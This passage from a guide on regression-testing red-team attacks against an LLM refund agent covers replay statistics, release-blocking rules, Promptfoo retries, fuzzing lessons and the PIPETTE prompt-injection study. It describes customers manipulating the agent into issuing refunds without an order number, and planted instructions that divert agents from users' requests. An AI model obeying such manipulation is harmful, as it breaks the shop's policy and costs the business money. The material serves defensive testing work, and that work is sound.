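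The check should compare the number in the tool call with the customer's messages. If it only looks for an empty field, the agent could pass by inventing a number. The tester should also count attempted calls separately from completed refunds. If the developer changes the tool to reject such calls, completed refunds should fall to zero, but attempted calls will still show how often customers can talk the agent into breaking the policy.

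Zhang and colleagues make this kind of check possible by giving agents imitation tools and planting markers that reveal an unsafe action without causing real harm. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, recommends exact rules for failures with a recognisable sign, such as a reply that contains a private email address. Such a rule can miss the same information in a new format, so it needs updating when a variant gets past it. For harmful advice and other failures that exist only in the text, the guide recommends a model judge that the team has compared with human labels on both attacks and legitimate requests.

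### Variants and the stored record

The recorded messages are one way to exploit the missing check in the refund tool. Variants might give the agent a different story, use another language, ask about another product or supply somebody else's order number. An attacker model can write them, but the tester should try each one on the unrepaired agent first, because a variant that never worked there can't show whether a repair made a difference.

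It helps to withhold some of the variants from the developers. Suppose the repaired agent resists all 40 replays of the recorded attack, but the withheld variants still obtain refunds in 14 of 40 attempts. Then the repair probably blocked the recorded wording without fixing the weakness. Once the developers have seen a withheld variant, the tester needs to replace it.

The stored test should include the full record described earlier, the check, the severity, and the repeat rate as a count, such as 12 of 40, with a date and version. A later tester can use the count to work out how many replays the test needs. Braintrust advises keeping attacks separate from ordinary quality tests, because refusing may be right for an attack but wrong for a normal customer.

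### Setting the pass rule

Suppose the developer rewrites the system prompt, and the recorded attack then succeeds in 3 of 40 replays, down from 12 of 40. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this drop would be if the rewrite had no effect. If the 15 successes had been distributed at random across all 80 replays, the chance of three or fewer landing in the new version's 40 would be about 1%. This one-sided p-value is good evidence that the rewrite lowered the attack's success rate.

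The attack still works, however. Three refunds in 40 is 7.5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 20%. At a rate of 7.5%, a customer who opened ten chats would have a 54% chance of getting at least one refund. A significant improvement is therefore not enough to pass the test.

Even 40 clean replays leave some doubt. The largest repeat rate that would still produce them at least 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)^40 = 0.05, which is about 7%. (The Wilson interval given earlier for the same result reached 9% because it is two-sided and uses a different approximation.) To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a chosen limit, the tester needs this many replays with no refunds:

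| Limit on the repeat rate | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Replaying the six-message refund attack 299 times takes 1,794 customer messages, or 60% of the shop's budget of 3,000 for a release. Replays run before a change to the agent can't count towards the 299.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent tests instead of two. A test passes if the whole confidence interval is on the safe side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the unsafe side, and is inconclusive otherwise. With a limit of 10% and 40 replays, 12 refunds would fail (18% to 45%), 3 would be inconclusive (3% to 20%), and 0 would pass (0% to 9%). An inconclusive result calls for more replays or a decision by a person, and the release software shouldn't treat it as a pass.

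Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per test, so a suite of 50 tests would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. The price depends heavily on the agent, since Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about three cents each. The number of runs needed also depends on the agent's normal pass rate. Bhardwaj's formula gives 100 runs at 95% and 190 at 90%, although the paper's example for 90% reports 109.

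A sequential test can reduce the cost. The tester looks at the evidence after every replay and stops as soon as it is strong enough, using limits that allow for the repeated looking. Suppose the shop wants to tell a repeat rate of 30% from one of 5%, with roughly a 5% risk of error either way:

- The odds start at 1 to 1.
- Each refund multiplies the odds in favour of 30% by 6 (0.30 / 0.05).
- Each clean replay multiplies them by 0.74 (0.70 / 0.95).
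- The test stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction.

Ten clean replays in a row are enough to decide for 5%, and two refunds in the first four are enough to decide for 30%. In Bhardwaj's experiments with ordinary agent tasks, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. But ten clean replays show only that 5% fits better than 30%, and they are still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. A sequential test with these settings therefore suits a quick check during development better than a final decision about a serious failure.

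### Blocking a release on any success or on a rise

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises teams to turn discovered attacks into automated tests and to require every new deployment to pass them all. Suppose a suite replays 100 independent attacks once each, and each attack still succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds and blocks the release is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With nine replays of each attack, the suite would block almost every release.

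The alternative is to block a release only when an attack's success rate rises. Suppose the refund attack failed in all 40 replays on the last version. Four refunds in 40 replays on the new version would give a one-sided p-value of 0.058, so at the usual 5% level this rule would block the release only if there were at least five. The table shows how often each rule would block the new version after 40 replays.

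| True repeat rate of the new version | Block on any refund | Block on a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 87% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 37% |
| 30% | almost 100% | 99.7% |

A rule based on a rise usually lets through a version on which the attack works 10% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests makes the rule even less likely to catch such a version. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm across the suite. With 100 tests, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0005 or less, which would take 11 refunds in 40. A tester could instead keep the ordinary 5% level, run another 40 replays of any attack whose rise is significant at that level, and block the release only if the new replays confirm the rise.

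Severity should decide between the two rules. Braintrust recommends blocking a change if any safety-critical case gets worse, and using agreed thresholds for less serious categories. For the shop, a single confirmed disclosure of another customer's address is reason enough to block a release. So is a completed refund without an order number after the developer has repaired the tool, because the code should make that impossible. The rate of attempted refund calls depends on the model's judgement and may never reach zero, so the shop could block the release when the rate rises or exceeds a fixed limit. Without the fixed limit, the rate could creep up over several releases without any one rise being significant.

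Blocking a release also leaves the old version in service. If both versions have the same 1% failure, blocking the new one doesn't protect anyone from it. If that failure is serious, the shop would do better to switch off the refund tool until the developer has fixed it.

### Promptfoo's retry strategy

Some testing tools bring back old failures automatically, but not always in their original form. According to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, the feature creates a regression testing system from earlier scans. In its example, the tester asks for five hate-speech tests, and Promptfoo:

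1. generates five new tests
2. finds earlier failures of the same type for the same target
3. combines the two groups and removes duplicates
4. keeps the five most relevant tests
5. passes these to later strategies, such as a jailbreak strategy that transforms them.

The final suite can therefore omit an old failure or include it with changed text. The documentation doesn't explain how Promptfoo measures relevance. It is also unclear what the limit covers, because one passage applies it only to old failures, while the example applies it to old and new tests together. Either way, two scans of an unchanged target may contain different tests, so a change in the failure rate doesn't show that the target has changed.

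The history is also easy to lose. Promptfoo identifies the target by its label, so renaming the shop's agent would separate it from its old failures. The strategy reads only the local database, so a colleague's computer or a new test server may have no old failures to retry. Promptfoo advises users to review and grade the latest scan before generating new tests, presumably because the judge's mistakes would otherwise be retried as old failures.

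The retry strategy is convenient for starting new searches from old weaknesses, but exact regression testing still requires the custom test described earlier.

### Lessons from fuzzing and flaky tests

Conventional software testing has an established version of this procedure. Fuzzing tools feed a program altered inputs until one makes it fail. The Go programming language's built-in fuzzing tool tries to shorten the failing input and saves it with the project's tests, which include it by default from then on. *Fixing a bug*, from the documentation for Google's fuzzing service ClusterFuzz, describes a daily rerun of saved cases to check whether fixes are correct.

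Go's documentation advises developers to keep the code under test fast and deterministic so that failures are easy to reproduce. Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes* explains that ClusterFuzz generally doesn't report crashes it can't reproduce reliably. Applying that policy to attacks would discard the refund finding, as would a 50% bug bounty threshold.

ClusterFuzz makes an exception for crashes that happen often. The developer tries a likely fix, waits a couple of days and checks whether the crash has stopped appearing in the statistics. The shop could similarly use its live logs to count refunds made without a customer-supplied order number, before and after a repair. A count of zero would be weak evidence if few customers had tried the attack, but the method needs no replay and covers attacks the tester never thought of.

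Software teams also deal with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on unchanged code. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agent tests to flaky tests and concludes that no comprehensive framework exists for managing the variation across models, prompts, tools and memory.

Rerunning a flaky test until it passes, which is the usual treatment, would hide a real attack. Atlassian's *Introducing the retry step failure strategy for Bitbucket Pipelines* describes a setting that does this for failed steps, up to a maximum number of retries. If the refund test could run up to three times under this setting, it would block the release only when all three replays produced a refund, which happens 2.7% of the time at a repeat rate of 30%. Counting a refund in any of three replays as a failure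 would detect the problem 66% of the time.

Retries are appropriate when a test doesn't finish. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to test car infotainment software, and reports five runs of each of six tests under identical conditions. For each test, every run that reached a verdict reached the same one. The variation came from runs that stopped with an error, mostly in tests with more than seven steps. A tester can rerun a refund test after a server error without biasing the result if the error is unrelated to the agent's answer. Rerunning it because the attack succeeded would bias the result in the agent's favour.

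### Duplicate findings

An adaptive search that finds a successful technique tends to use it again, so a large suite may cover only a few weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in attacks used to train agents. It ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks in which a planted instruction is meant to divert the agent from the user's request. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

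He and colleagues then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and tested them with three attack methods they hadn't used in training. With reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks under the most successful attack, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three combinations of model and training method.

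The test was small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the rates represent 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and that the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. A two-sided Fisher test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could explain even the largest gap. The other three gaps were only one or two tasks. The results show that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it makes the defence worse.

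He and colleagues also looked for repetition directly. They used a language model to explain how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out the details of the task, and reduced the explanations to a set of recurring techniques. They then used another model to grade, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a separate collection of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. A new search that rewarded unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.60, but its reward included the same kind of score, which may have favoured it in the comparison.

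Both older tools tried to encourage variety by measuring differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Comparing the text of two findings is therefore a poor way to detect duplicates. Different names and account numbers can make two uses of the same technique look different, and a single attack can combine several techniques.

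For a small suite, the tester can describe how each attack works in one sentence, without names or products, and group the findings that match. The tester should then report results by weakness as well as by test. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 tests exploit the missing check in the refund tool, and each of the other 20 exploits a different weakness. Repairing the tool could raise the pass rate from 0% to 80% while leaving 20 of the 21 weaknesses open.

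### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A repaired agent may have learned to resist only the attacks in the suite. Hidden variants help detect this, and periodic new searches can find attacks that differ more from the recorded ones. According to Zorz, when agents that He and colleagues trained with their own method faced ready-made attacks, the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded against the trained agents on up to 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. These figures cover different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a suite of ready-made attacks alone would have missed the remaining weakness.

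A test can also stop working when the application changes. If a developer renames the refund tool, a check that searches the log for the old name will no longer find refunds, so the test will pass even if the attack succeeds. A false pass can also occur if the shop starts to require a login, deletes the test customer's order or adds a question that the recorded messages don't answer.

An agent that has become less useful may also pass the regression test. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% or 16% after learning from recorded examples of correct behaviour under attack.

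The shop can detect most of these problems by pairing the attack with a legitimate refund request. The refund should succeed, and the check for unauthorised refunds should find it in the log. If either fails, the attack's result is invalid and the release software should report an error.

### Retiring a test

Teams disagree about how long to keep old tests. Braintrust recommends keeping every confirmed finding in the suite. SQLite's developers save past fuzzing cases but rerun only a few thousand "interesting" ones with their standard tests. For attacks on language models, pruning the suite makes more sense than keeping every finding in it, because the replays have to fit within the cap suggested earlier.

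A regression test is still useful after a long series of passes, because its purpose is to detect a failure that has gone away and might return. The shop can retire the test if it has removed the feature, if another test exploits the same weakness more reliably, or if an exact test of the code now covers that weakness. For example, once an automated test confirms that the refund tool rejects every call without a customer-supplied order number, the shop no longer needs hundreds of conversations to check for completed refunds. It may still want a few to see how often the agent attempts such a refund.

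If the recorded messages no longer fit the application but the weakness could still exist, the tester should resume the attacker model to produce a replacement before retiring the test.

Retired attacks should go into an archive with the date and the reason. The tester can run the archived attacks before changing the model or making a major redesign, when old weaknesses are most likely to return, and move any that work again back into the regular suite.
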